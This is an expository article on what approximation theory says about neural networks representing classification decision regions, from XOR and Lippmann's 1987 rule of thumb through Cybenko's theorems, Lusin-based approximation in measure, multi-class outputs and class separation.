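# Neural networks as classifiers: what approximation theory says about representing decision boundaries

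## Classifiers, score functions and decision regions

A classifier is a rule that gives every input one label from a fixed, finite list. A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam", and a digit reader gives each image one of ten labels. When the inputs are lists of numbers, a classifier divides the space of these lists into regions, one per label. The approximation theory of neural classifiers concerns which regions neural networks can produce, how accurately they can produce them, and how many neurons this takes. Much of the difficulty arises because a network computes a continuous function, while the label jumps at the boundary between regions.

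The input space is the set of all possible inputs. Here it is d-dimensional space or a part of it, often the unit cube, where every coordinate is between 0 and 1. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784-dimensional space. A classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, is determined by the set A of inputs it labels 1. The indicator function of A equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

Networks usually compute a continuous, real-valued score function f rather than computing that function directly, and a simple rule turns the score into a label. With two labels, the usual rule is a threshold t: the label is 1 where f(x) ≥ t and 0 elsewhere. With more labels, there is one score for each, and the label with the largest score is chosen. *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets* (Lippmann, 1987) describes classifiers in these terms, with one stage that computes a matching score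 for each class and another that selects the maximum. For two labels, the largest-score rule is also a threshold rule, because f₁ ≥ f₀ exactly when f₁ − f₀ ≥ 0.

The decision region of a label is the set of inputs that get that label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where decision regions meet. If f is continuous, it equals the threshold t at every boundary point, but it can also equal t elsewhere. For example, f(x) = x² with threshold 0 equals the threshold at x = 0, but every input gets label 1, so there is no boundary. Many score functions produce the same regions, since multiplying f − t by 1,000 changes no label. A network can therefore classify perfectly while its scores are far from the 0s and 1s of the indicator function.

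### Neurons and layers

A neuron takes numbers x₁, …, x_d, forms the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the result. The w's are its weights and b is its bias. A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. With one hidden layer of N neurons and a plain weighted sum at the end, the score function is

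f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N) + c,

where each w_j is now a whole list of weights and w_j·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Width is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer. Depth is the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the inputs, so the network above has width N and depth 2. Older papers count differently. Lippmann's "two-layer perceptron" has one hidden layer, and Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, used "three-layer" for the same thing because he counted the inputs too. Stating the number of hidden layers avoids the confusion.

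This section uses three activation functions. The threshold function, or hard limiter, is 1 when its argument is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid is a smoothed version of it. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, defined a sigmoid as any function that tends to 1 as its argument goes to +∞ and to 0 as its argument goes to −∞. The standard example is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The ReLU, max(0, s), is not a sigmoid because it grows without limit, but ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is one because it climbs from 0 to 1 and stays there. Sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear, so the score function of a ReLU network consists of flat facets. The decision boundary also consists of flat pieces, unless the score equals the threshold on an entire facet.

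### The XOR points

A single neuron with a threshold splits the input space along the set where w·x + b = 0. This set is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. The standard example of a function that one neuron cannot represent is XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives label 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. So (0,1) and (1,0) get label 1, while (0,0) and (1,1) get label 0.

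Suppose a line separated them, with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b at least 0 on the label-1 points and negative on the others. The label-1 points require w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. The label-0 points require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, the label-1 pair and the label-0 pair have the same midpoint, (½, ½), which would have to lie on both sides of the line.

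Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), f = h₁ − 2h₂,

and give label 1 where f ≥ ½.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Score f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the coordinates (h₁, h₂), the hidden layer maps both label-1 points to (1,0) and the other two to (0,0) and (2,1), so a straight line can now separate the two classes.

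In the input space, f depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. It is 0 for s ≤ 0, rises to 1 at s = 1, and then falls with slope −1, so f ≥ ½ exactly when ½ ≤ s ≤ 3/2. The decision region of label 1 is therefore a diagonal strip bounded by two parallel lines, and the decision region of label 0 is the two half-planes outside the strip. Each of the four points lies about 0.35 from the nearest boundary line.

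The network g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|, again with threshold ½, has the same size and also classifies all four points correctly. Its strip runs along the other diagonal and has label 0, so the two separate half-planes now have label 1. The two networks give the same labels at the four XOR points, but at the centre of the square f gives label 1 and g gives label 0.

### Expressive power, generalisation, optimisation

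Expressive power is one of three questions that are often confused in claims about what networks "can do". It concerns whether any setting of the weights produces the desired rule. A network without a hidden layer cannot compute XOR, for example, but one with two hidden ReLU neurons can. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) defined the representational capability of a network as the range of mappings it can implement as its weights vary. They noted that knowing no suitable weights exist saves a futile search, but knowing they do exist does not guarantee that any training method will find them.

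Generalisation concerns whether enough labelled examples would single out the right rule, or one close to it. The four XOR points do not single it out, since f and g both fit them. Expressive power makes the problem harder, because a family of networks rich enough to contain the right rule usually contains many wrong ones that fit the same examples.

Optimisation concerns the procedure that sets the weights, usually small steps that reduce the error on the examples. This procedure can fail even on XOR. If both hidden neurons start as ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1), they output 0 on all four points, and so does any small variation of them. The steps then change only the constant added at the end, so the network gives all four points the same label however many steps follow, even though weights that solve the problem exist.

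Most theorems about decision boundaries concern only expressive power. DasGupta and co-authors (1995) write that approximation research "ignores the training question itself" and assumes that the best network of a given architecture has already been found. Setting training aside is reasonable, provided nobody reads such a theorem as a forecast of accuracy. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) list possible causes of an algorithm's wrong results in practice, including too little data, the wrong kind of data, incorrect modelling assumptions and a deficiency of the algorithm itself. A proof that a suitable network exists rules out one possible cause, an architecture too poor for the task.

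### Which regions? The state of the question in 1988

The perceptron, the trainable threshold neuron of the 1950s and 1960s, was trained by a simple procedure that changed the weights only after an error. Its decision regions were half-spaces, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used XOR to illustrate this limitation in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Hidden layers were a known remedy, but nobody had an effective way to train them until backpropagation, which uses the output error to calculate how to adjust the weights of every layer, came into wide use in 1986. What hidden layers could represent then became a practical question for anyone choosing an architecture.

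Most readers took their answer from a widely read 1987 tutorial by Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. He repeated its rule of thumb in *Neural Network Classifiers for Speech Recognition* (Lippmann, 1988). According to this rule, a network of threshold neurons with no hidden layer forms a half-space. With one hidden layer, it forms a convex region (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points), which may be bounded or unbounded. With two hidden layers, it forms regions as complex as any classification algorithm requires.

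In a threshold network, each neuron in the first hidden layer outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. A neuron in the next layer can compute a logical AND. With four inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 3½, it switches on only when all four inputs are on, so four suitably chosen half-planes give a square. A final neuron with threshold ½ computes an OR, which joins several such convex pieces into one region, connected or not, such as an L-shape made from two rectangles.

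This recipe is sufficient, but the word "arbitrary" needs qualifying. Finitely many threshold neurons produce only flat-sided regions, so they cannot represent a disc exactly, although Reed and Marks note that enough neurons can approximate any smooth boundary. Sietsma (1990), in the Usenet post *Re: Lippmann paper*, defended the analysis on similar grounds while other readers were listing the article's errors. The analysis had at least established that two hidden layers suffice, before proofs that one is enough appeared in 1989.

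The incorrect part was the claim that one hidden layer can form only convex regions. The output neuron does not have to act as an AND. If the ReLUs in the network g are replaced by two threshold neurons, one that switches on when x₁ − x₂ ≥ ½ and one that switches on when x₂ − x₁ ≥ ½, and the output neuron acts as an OR, the region of label 1 is again two separate half-planes. A shorter argument is that reversing the sign of the score swaps the labels, so a network that can form a square can also form the region outside it, which is not convex. Lippmann had already worded the claim more carefully in 1988, writing that one hidden layer "typically" forms convex regions.

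Bounded counterexamples took a little more ingenuity. Alexis Wieland and Russell Leighton published a C-shaped region in 1987, made with ten hidden neurons. Huang and Lippmann, in *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, a paper published in 1988 with Lippmann himself as co-author, gave a one-hidden-layer network with two disjoint regions and ten further examples of complex shapes. A region of this kind is easy to write down. Let u be the threshold function and take

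S = u(x₁) − u(x₁ − 1) + u(x₁ − 2) − u(x₁ − 3) + u(x₂) − u(x₂ − 1).

The first four terms add up to 1 when x₁ is between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and to 0 otherwise. The last two add up to 1 when x₂ is between 0 and 1. So S exceeds 3/2 only on two unit squares with a gap between them, which shows that a single layer of six hidden neurons can produce a disconnected region.

*Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz, 1991) dealt with a weaker version of the old belief, that one hidden layer could form nonconvex regions but only connected ones. Makhoul and co-authors had already refuted it in 1989, explained how disconnected regions arise, and derived an expression for the number of cells, the pieces into which the hidden neurons' hyperplanes cut the input space. The six lines above make 15 cells, and six lines in a less regular arrangement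 can make up to 22. All points in a cell produce the same pattern of 0s and 1s in the hidden layer, so the output neuron can only accept or reject whole cells. Because the output neuron is itself a single perceptron, it can accept a given collection of cells, and no others, exactly when a hyperplane separates their hidden patterns from those of the remaining cells.

Huang and Lippmann also saw a drawback to using a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron affects a whole half-plane, so the regions share their edges. In their disjoint example, a small error in the slopes of two lines might slightly enlarge one region and wipe out the other. They also trained sigmoid networks by back propagation on nine of their shapes, with up to 250,000 presentations of examples per run. In two of the nine cases, networks with one hidden layer failed to separate the disjoint regions within that limit, while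 networks with two hidden layers succeeded. Overall, they found no significant difference between the architectures in speed or final error. These small experiments used the training methods of the time, so they are poor evidence about training today, but they show that the gap between what a network can represent and what training finds was already visible in early work.

By 1988 the old rule no longer held, but no general result had replaced it. Huang and Lippmann thought their examples suggested that one hidden layer could form regions of any shape, but wrote that they knew of "no general proof". Nils Nilsson had proved in a 1965 book that one hidden layer can divide any finite set of points into two chosen groups, but this does not determine how the network classifies the space between the points. By Funahashi's account, Richard Duda and Harold Fossum had shown in 1966 that multilayer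 networks can realise any piecewise linear region, but they had not settled what a single hidden layer can do. Funahashi dismissed Lippmann's claim about arbitrary regions as "only an intuitive assertion".

Examples could not close the gap, because the available test worked on one network at a time. It checks whether the hidden patterns are separable for a fixed set of hyperplanes. If they are not, adding hyperplanes cuts the cells more finely and may make the patterns separable, so a failed check does not rule out the region. An impossibility proof has to cover every finite set of hyperplanes. Researchers had also not agreed on what "form a region" should mean. The counterexamples were exact constructions with threshold neurons, while the networks people trained had sigmoids and smooth scores, for which a close approximation might be enough. When Cybenko submitted his paper in October 1988,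 he described the exact class of decision regions for one hidden layer as a "long-standing question". He answered with an approximation theorem, which shows that one hidden layer of continuous sigmoid neurons can match any reasonable division of the unit cube, except on a set of arbitrarily small volume.

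## Continuous outputs and discontinuous labels

The result about regions follows from the universal approximation theorem, a more general result about continuous functions, such as score functions. Extending the theorem to labels takes an extra step because a label function jumps between values. This step reduces accuracy somewhat near the jumps or on a small set elsewhere.

### The universal approximation theorem

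Let σ be any continuous sigmoid, and let G be the weighted sum computed by a network with one hidden layer of N neurons that use σ. For every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, some such G satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. This is called uniform approximation because the same ε applies at every point. The theorem sets no limit on N or on the size of the weights.

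Cybenko argued by contradiction. Let S be the set of all such sums, for every N. Adding two of them, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another, so S is a linear subspace of the continuous functions. Suppose that some continuous function stays out of reach of S. The Hahn–Banach theorem then supplies a continuous linear functional L, a rule assigning a number to each continuous function, that is 0 on all of S without being 0 everywhere. By the Riesz representation theorem, L is integration against a finite signed measure μ, which one can picture as positive and negative mass spread over the cube. Every single neuron belongs to S, so

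∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all w and b.

Cybenko calls an activation function σ "discriminatory" if μ = 0 is the only measure with this property. For such a σ, L must be 0 everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that L is nonzero.

It remains to show that sigmoids are discriminatory. Replace w·x + b by λ(w·x + b) + φ and let λ grow. The neuron's output tends to 1 where w·x + b > 0 and to 0 where w·x + b < 0, and on the hyperplane between them it stays at σ(φ). The integral is 0 throughout, so in the limit

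μ(half-space) + σ(φ)·μ(hyperplane) = 0 for every φ.

Since σ(φ) takes more than one value, both measures are 0. Positive and negative mass could still cancel, so the proof is not finished, as it would be if μ had only positive mass. For a fixed w, the slabs between parallel hyperplanes also have measure 0. Functions of w·x that are constant on slabs therefore integrate to 0, and so do their limits, including sin(w·x) and cos(w·x). These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and a measure whose Fourier transform is zero is itself zero.

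The argument doesn't give the weights or a value of N. For one-dimensional inputs, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a direct construction with threshold neurons. The output starts at f(0), and at each point of a grid a neuron adds the change in f since the previous grid point. If f changes by at most ρ per unit of input, a staircase of about ρ/ε steps stays within ε of f.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved the theorem for every non-decreasing sigmoid, continuous or not. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, generalized the condition on the activation function. They showed that if the function is bounded on bounded intervals and continuous outside a negligible set of points, one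 hidden layer gives universal approximation exactly when the function is not a polynomial.

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum G is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons it has, so these sums cannot approximate every continuous function. To show that any non-polynomial σ is enough, Leshno and colleagues reduced the problem to functions of one variable. When σ is smooth, the quotient [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h is a network with two neurons, and it tends to xσ′(wx + b) as h shrinks to 0. Differentiating k times with respect to w and setting w = 0 gives xᵏ multiplied by the constant σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b). If σ is not a polynomial, some b makes that constant non-zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial and every continuous function on a bounded interval. Leshno and colleagues first smooth activation functions that have kinks or jumps,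 so the result also covers the ReLU.

Without the bias b, the activation function sin produces only odd functions of one variable, and no sum of those comes close to the cosine on [−1, 1].

### A gap of one half

Let A be the region with label 1 and let p be a point on its boundary, so points of A and points outside A both lie arbitrarily close to p. Suppose a continuous function f stayed within some δ < ½ of the indicator function of A near p. Then f would be at least 1 − δ at the nearby points of A and at most δ at the nearby points outside. By continuity, f(p) would be both at least 1 − δ and at most δ, which is impossible because δ < ½. The largest error is therefore at least ½ in every neighbourhood of p, however small.

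The constant function ½ differs from the indicator by exactly ½ everywhere, and no continuous network of any size has a smaller worst-case error. Mhaskar and O'Dowd therefore write in *A signal separation view of classification* (2026) that universal approximation "does not apply directly" to the label function.

Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2020), in *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions*, make the same point about piecewise continuous functions. The average error can be controlled, but the worst-case error cannot be where the pieces fail to match. To address this, they add one discontinuous unit to the network and train the parts around it separately, because gradients cannot usefully pass through a jump. A classifier's threshold is already a discontinuous unit of this sort.

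A small average error keeps the mislabelled volume small. With the threshold at ½, every mislabelled point has a score at least ½ away from its indicator value, so the mislabelled volume is at most twice the average of |G − indicator| over the cube. Cybenko proved that sums of bounded sigmoids, including the discontinuous hard limiter, can make this average as small as desired.

### Small error outside a small set

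Cybenko's Theorem 3 concerns decision regions. Suppose the cube is divided into finitely many measurable sets P₁, …, P_k (sets with a well-defined volume), and let f(x) = j for x in P_j. For every ε > 0, there are a sum G with one hidden layer and a set D of volume at least 1 − ε such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in D. This is called approximation in measure. If ε < ½, rounding G(x) to the nearest whole number gives the right label everywhere on D, so the mislabelled points have total volume at most ε.

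The proof begins with Lusin's theorem, by which every measurable function on the cube agrees with some continuous function h outside a set of volume at most ε. The theorem applies even to functions that are discontinuous at every point. *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression* (2024) gives the example of the indicator function of the rational numbers. This function is 0 except on the rationals, which have total length 0, so we can take h = 0.

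In general, Lusin's theorem provides a closed set on which f, restricted to that set, is continuous. The Tietze extension theorem then extends the restricted function continuously to the whole cube. With two labels one can write h down. Choose a closed set K₁ inside A and a closed set K₀ inside its complement, so that together they leave out a volume of at most ε. Measurable sets always allow this. Two disjoint closed sets in the cube are a positive distance apart, and

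h(x) = dist(x, K₀) / (dist(x, K₀) + dist(x, K₁))

is continuous, equals 1 on K₁ and equals 0 on K₀. All the values in between occur within the left-out volume.

Since h is continuous, the universal approximation theorem applies and gives a G within ε of h at every point of the cube. On D = K₀ ∪ K₁, h equals f, so G is within ε of f there. Off D, G is still within ε of h, but h need not be close to the label.

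### Errors within a strip

Theorem 3 limits the volume of the errors and leaves open where they are. A small ball of wrong labels in the middle of a region would be compatible with it. For a closed region A, Cybenko gave a second construction that fixes the location. Let

r(x) = max(0, 1 − dist(x, A)/ε).

This ramp is 1 on A, falls steadily with distance from A, and is 0 at distance ε or more. We choose a network G that differs from r by less than ½ at every point, and assign label 1 where G ≥ ½. Then G is above ½ on A and below ½ at distance ε or more, so the only possible errors are points outside A but within ε of it that receive label 1. We call a representation off-boundary if all its labels are correct except possibly within ε of the decision boundary.

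As ε shrinks to 0, the volume of the strip around a closed set also shrinks to 0, so the location guarantee eventually controls volume as well, though perhaps slowly. In 100 dimensions, let A be the set of points in the unit cube whose coordinates are all at most 0.99. The points with exactly one coordinate above 0.99 all lie within 0.01 of A, and they make up 37 per cent of the cube's volume. If inputs are uniform, a strip of width 0.01 can therefore contain more than a third of them. In high dimensions, a classifier that is correct except near the boundary may not be correct nearly everywhere.

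A network that is accurate away from the boundary can be written down explicitly. Chu and Kuo (2025), in *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, surround a convex region in the plane with an m-sided polygon and use one neuron σ(κ(h − u·x)) for each side, where u is the outward unit direction, h is the position of the side and κ is the sharpness. The threshold on the sum of the neurons' outputs is m − ½, as for the AND of m threshold neurons. A neuron's output lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only in a band about 9.2/κ thick around its line. With κ = 1,000 the band is less than 0.01 thick, and for polygons with fewer than 50 sides all errors in representing the polygon fall inside such bands.

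Chu and Kuo measure closeness by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set. A small Hausdorff distance alone would be a weak guarantee. A square with thousands of pinholes is very close to the full square by this measure, but a point in a pinhole has the wrong label and may be far from the square's edge. The bands in Chu and Kuo's proof rule out such errors.

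### Does continuity force mistakes?

After Theorem 3, Cybenko remarked that because of continuity "we are always in the position of having to make some incorrect decisions". The gap of one half shows that this is true when the score is meant to match the label values, but it is not true in general when the labels come from thresholding the score.

A half-space is the simplest counterexample. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is at least ½ exactly when s ≥ 0. A single neuron with threshold ½ therefore gives label 1 exactly where w·x + b ≥ 0, boundary included, with no errors at all. Nor is this peculiar to flat boundaries. For any closed set A, the function −dist(x, A) is continuous, equals 0 on A and is negative everywhere else, so

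A = {x : −dist(x, A) ≥ 0}.

Every closed region is thus the exact decision region of some continuous score.

The set where a continuous score is at least t is always closed, so it cannot equal a region that contains only part of its boundary, such as the half-open interval (0.3, 0.6]. The unavoidable errors are on the boundary, which has volume 0 for ordinary regions.

The remark holds in full for some regions. One can build a set A of numbers in [0, 1] such that A and its complement both have positive length inside every interval. The construction uses closed sets that have positive length but contain no interval. Repeatedly removing middle pieces from an interval produces such a set, provided the total length removed stays below the length of the interval. We go through the intervals with rational endpoints one by one, and in each we choose two such sets, disjoint from each other and from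 all those chosen before. This is always possible because the finitely many sets already chosen leave some smaller interval free. We put one set of each pair in A and leave the other out.

For any threshold t, a continuous score f mislabels a set of positive length in every open interval I. If f < t at some point of I, then f < t on a smaller interval around that point. All of that smaller interval gets label 0, although a part of positive length belongs to A. If f is never below t in I, all of I gets label 1, although a part of positive length lies outside A.

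Theorem 3 still applies to A, so the total length of the errors can be made as small as one likes. However, no theorem could confine the errors to a narrow strip around the boundary, because every point of [0, 1] is a boundary point of A. No one expects a practical classifier to face such a set, but the example shows why a result covering all measurable regions cannot also locate the errors.

### What a finite network can match exactly

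The score −dist(x, A) is continuous, but a finite network may not be able to compute it. For ordinary closed regions, exact classification is limited by what a finite network can compute, not by the continuity of its output.

Chu and Kuo recall that a ReLU network's score is the difference of two functions, each the maximum of finitely many weighted sums of the inputs. The network's decision regions therefore have boundaries made of finitely many flat pieces, which in the plane lie on finitely many lines. A line meets a circle in at most two points, so these lines cover only finitely many points of the circle. No ReLU network, of any width or depth, can therefore have a disc as its exact decision region, though it can have a polygon with a thousand sides.

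Exactness and universal approximation are separate properties, and the squaring function s² makes this plain. It is a polynomial, so one hidden layer of squaring neurons is not universal. Yet two such neurons represent a disc exactly, since the disc of radius R about (c₁, c₂) is the set where

−(x₁ − c₁)² − (x₂ − c₂)² ≥ −R².

The ReLU is universal and cannot do this.

With an unusual activation function, a network can even match the label values exactly on the classes. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, used a function that follows a triangular wave for positive inputs and s/(1 + |s|) for negative ones. They proved that, for inputs in d dimensions, a network with 12 hidden layers of 36d(2d + 1) neurons each (360 per layer in the plane) can take a prescribed rational value on each of finitely many disjoint, closed and bounded classes. Such classes are a positive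 distance apart, so the score has room to change between them. The network's size does not depend on how intricate the classes are. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity may go into the weights instead, which might need a precision that grows exponentially with the dimension.

### An interval with four ReLUs

The difference between matching values and matching labels is easy to see on the interval A = [0.3, 0.6]. Let

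f(x) = 100·[ReLU(x − 0.29) − ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.61)].

The first neuron starts a slope of 100 at 0.29 and the second cancels it at 0.3, where f has reached 1. The third starts a slope of −100 at 0.6, and the fourth cancels it at 0.61, where f is back at 0. Together, the four neurons compute Cybenko's ramp r exactly for ε = 0.01.

With the threshold at ½, label 1 goes to the points from 0.295 to 0.605. The intervals from 0.295 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.605, with a total length of 0.01, get the wrong label. Ramps of width 0.001 would cut this length to 0.001 but would need slopes of 1,000. The largest gap between the score and the indicator would not shrink, because just outside A the score is close to 1 and the indicator is 0.

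Those wrong labels come from the position of the ramps, and moving the ramps can remove them all. If the four kinks are at 0.295, 0.305, 0.595 and 0.605, the score crosses ½ exactly at 0.3 and 0.6. Matching only the labels takes just two ReLUs. The function 0.15 − |x − 0.45| is at least 0 exactly on A, and two ReLUs can represent it because |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

| Score function | Threshold | ReLUs | Steepest slope | Largest error in value | Length mislabelled |
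|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramps just outside A | ½ | 4 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ramps centred on the endpoints | ½ | 4 | 100 | ½ | 0 |
| 0.15 − \|x − 0.45\| | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A steeper score is still useful because errors in the score move its boundary less. If rounding or an imperfect approximation shifts the score by 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.001 when the slope is 100, but by 0.1, a third of the length of A, when the slope is 1. Similarly, Cybenko's construction places the whole ramp outside A so that an approximating network can err by almost ½ without mislabelling any point of A.

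### Three or more labels

Theorem 3 uses a single score to represent the class number. This causes a problem with classes 1, 2 and 3 that does not arise with two classes. Suppose that class 1 occupies the left half of [0, 1] and class 3 the right half. A continuous score that goes from 1 to 3 has to pass through 2. If the score rises along a ramp of width 0.01 and the classifier rounds to the nearest whole number, a stretch of length 0.005 gets label 2, although no point in [0, 1] belongs to class 2. A steeper ramp shortens this stretch but cannot remove it. Cybenko's remark is therefore correct in this setting, even though the boundary is a single point.

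Renumbering the classes helps when they lie in a row, but not when they are three sectors of a disc that meet at the centre. Each sector touches both of the others, so whichever class has the middle number will appear between the other two.

The usual design avoids this problem by giving each class its own output and choosing the class with the largest output. Suppose output j approximates, with error less than ½ everywhere, a ramp that is 1 on P_j and 0 at distance ε or more from P_j. At every input, the output for the correct class then exceeds ½, while the output for any class whose region is at least ε away is below ½. The network can therefore choose a wrong class only within ε of that class's region, so class 2 no longer appears between classes 1 and 3.

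Networks commonly pass these outputs through softmax, which converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and keeps their order, so the label with the largest value stays the same. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) extends the argument from Lusin's theorem to such classifiers, showing that for any measurable rule with finitely many labels and any δ > 0, some network gives the right label outside a set of volume at most δ.

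When the same input can occur with different labels, a network with softmax outputs can instead approximate the probability p(x) that the label is 1 given the input x. *Extending Universal Approximation Guarantees* (2022) argues that this probability can be continuous even though the label jumps, so the universal approximation theorem can apply. *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions* (2026) notes that a network followed by softmax can also approximate continuous class probabilities for several classes. If G stays within δ of p, thresholding G at ½ picks the more likely label wherever p differs from ½ by more than δ. This approach has no advantage when the input determines the label, because p is then the indicator function again.

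### Other distributions and unbounded inputs

Volume is the wrong measure of error when inputs are not uniformly distributed. In the interval example, the wrongly labelled points between 0.6 and 0.605 cover a length of 0.005, but if 40 per cent of all inputs fall there, at least 40 per cent of all labels are wrong. More commonly, the data are concentrated on a curve or surface. The entire dataset then has volume 0, so Theorem 3 as stated guarantees nothing about it.

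Hornik and colleagues dealt with this by replacing volume with an arbitrary probability distribution μ. For every measurable function g and every ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer is within ε of g except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε under μ. Lusin's theorem also holds for any such μ. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) states it for all regular measures, and these include every probability distribution on d-dimensional space.

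However, the network depends on the distribution μ. A single network with this guarantee for all distributions would need a small error at every point, because a distribution can put all its probability on one point. Such a uniformly small error is impossible when the labels have a boundary. Hornik and colleagues concluded that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. A change in the input distribution can also cause failures, since the errors of a network chosen for the old distribution may lie where the new inputs fall.

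Their result covers unbounded input spaces, because any distribution has all but ε of its probability inside some large ball, and errors outside that ball add at most ε to the probability of mislabeling. Uniform approximation over the whole space is much harder. A ReLU network with one real input has finitely many kinks and is linear beyond the last one, so its label changes at most once there. It therefore cannot match the region where sin x ≥ 0, which consists of infinitely many intervals, and it mislabels a set of infinite total length.

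van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, determined what remains possible. For a wide range of activation functions, including sigmoids and the ReLU, one hidden layer can uniformly approximate every continuous function on the whole space that tends to 0 far from the origin. Cybenko's ramp around a bounded closed region is such a function, since it is 0 beyond distance ε from the region. The off-boundary guarantee for bounded regions therefore extends from the cube to all of space.

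Unbounded regions are less uniform in their behaviour. van Nuland also showed that with sigmoids and at least two inputs, some networks with two hidden layers stay a fixed distance away from every network with one. A smoothed version of the logical AND is among the examples. The corresponding decision region, the quadrant where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, is nevertheless easy for one hidden layer. Let σ be the logistic sigmoid and give label 1 where

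σ(κx₁) + σ(κx₂) ≥ 3/2.

Outside the quadrant, one term is below ½ and the other is below 1, so the label is always 0. Inside it, the label is 1 whenever both coordinates are at least (log 3)/κ, because each term is then at least ¾. The two-neuron network therefore makes errors only within (log 3)/κ of the boundary, over the entire plane.

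## Separation between classes

If both classes come arbitrarily close to the same point, a continuous score cannot stay within less than one half of the label values at all inputs near that point. If empty space lies between the classes, there is no such point, and the score can change from one label value to the other where no inputs occur. Two classes C₊ and C₋ are separated if, for some δ > 0, every point of C₊ is at least δ away from every point of C₋. The largest such δ is the gap. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) states the same condition for a probability distribution on the unit cube, requiring a positive minimum distance between inputs with different labels.

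A class here contains only the inputs that can occur with a given label. Decision regions cover the whole input space, so they meet no matter how far apart the classes are.

### Disjoint, separated, linearly separable

Separation is stronger than disjointness. The intervals [0, ½) and [½, 1] share no point, but their gap is 0. Disjoint closed sets can also have gap 0 if they are unbounded. For example, the curve x₂ = 1/x₁ for x₁ > 0 never touches the x₁-axis but comes arbitrarily close to it.

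If two disjoint classes are both closed and bounded, the gap between them is positive. The distance dist(x, C₋) from x to the nearest point of C₋ is continuous in x, so it has a minimum on C₊, at some point p. If that minimum were 0, points of C₋ would lie arbitrarily close to p. Since C₋ is closed, p would then belong to both classes.

Two classes are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of C₊ strictly on one side and all of C₋ strictly on the other. This does not require a gap between the classes. For example, the line x₁ = 0 separates the half-planes x₁ > 0 and x₁ < 0, but the distance between them is zero. A gap does not guarantee linear separability either, since the two classes of XOR points are a distance of 1 apart and no line separates them.

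MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, shows the same difference in real data. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) uses linear programming to look for a separating hyperplane for each pair of digits. This method either finds a hyperplane or establishes that none exists, whereas a perceptron that has not converged might still find one later. Among the 60,000 training images, 38 of the 45 pairs are linearly separable. The other seven are 3 with 2, 5 or 8; 8 with 2 or 5; and 9 with 4 or 7. No digit is linearly separable from the other nine taken together. The digits are nevertheless far apart, since any two training images of different digits differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*).

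Some kinds of classifier must be large even when the gap between classes is wide. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, considered the points whose d coordinates are all 1 or −1, labelled by the product of the coordinates. Points with different labels differ by 2 in some coordinate, the most that the cube [−1, 1]^d allows. A decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time still needs at least γ·2^d nodes to reach an accuracy of ½ + γ. A ReLU network needs only d neurons in one hidden layer, because the label depends only on the sum of the coordinates, as it did for XOR.

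### A score built from distances

When the gap δ is positive, one can write down a suitable score:

s(x) = (dist(x, C₋) − dist(x, C₊))/δ.

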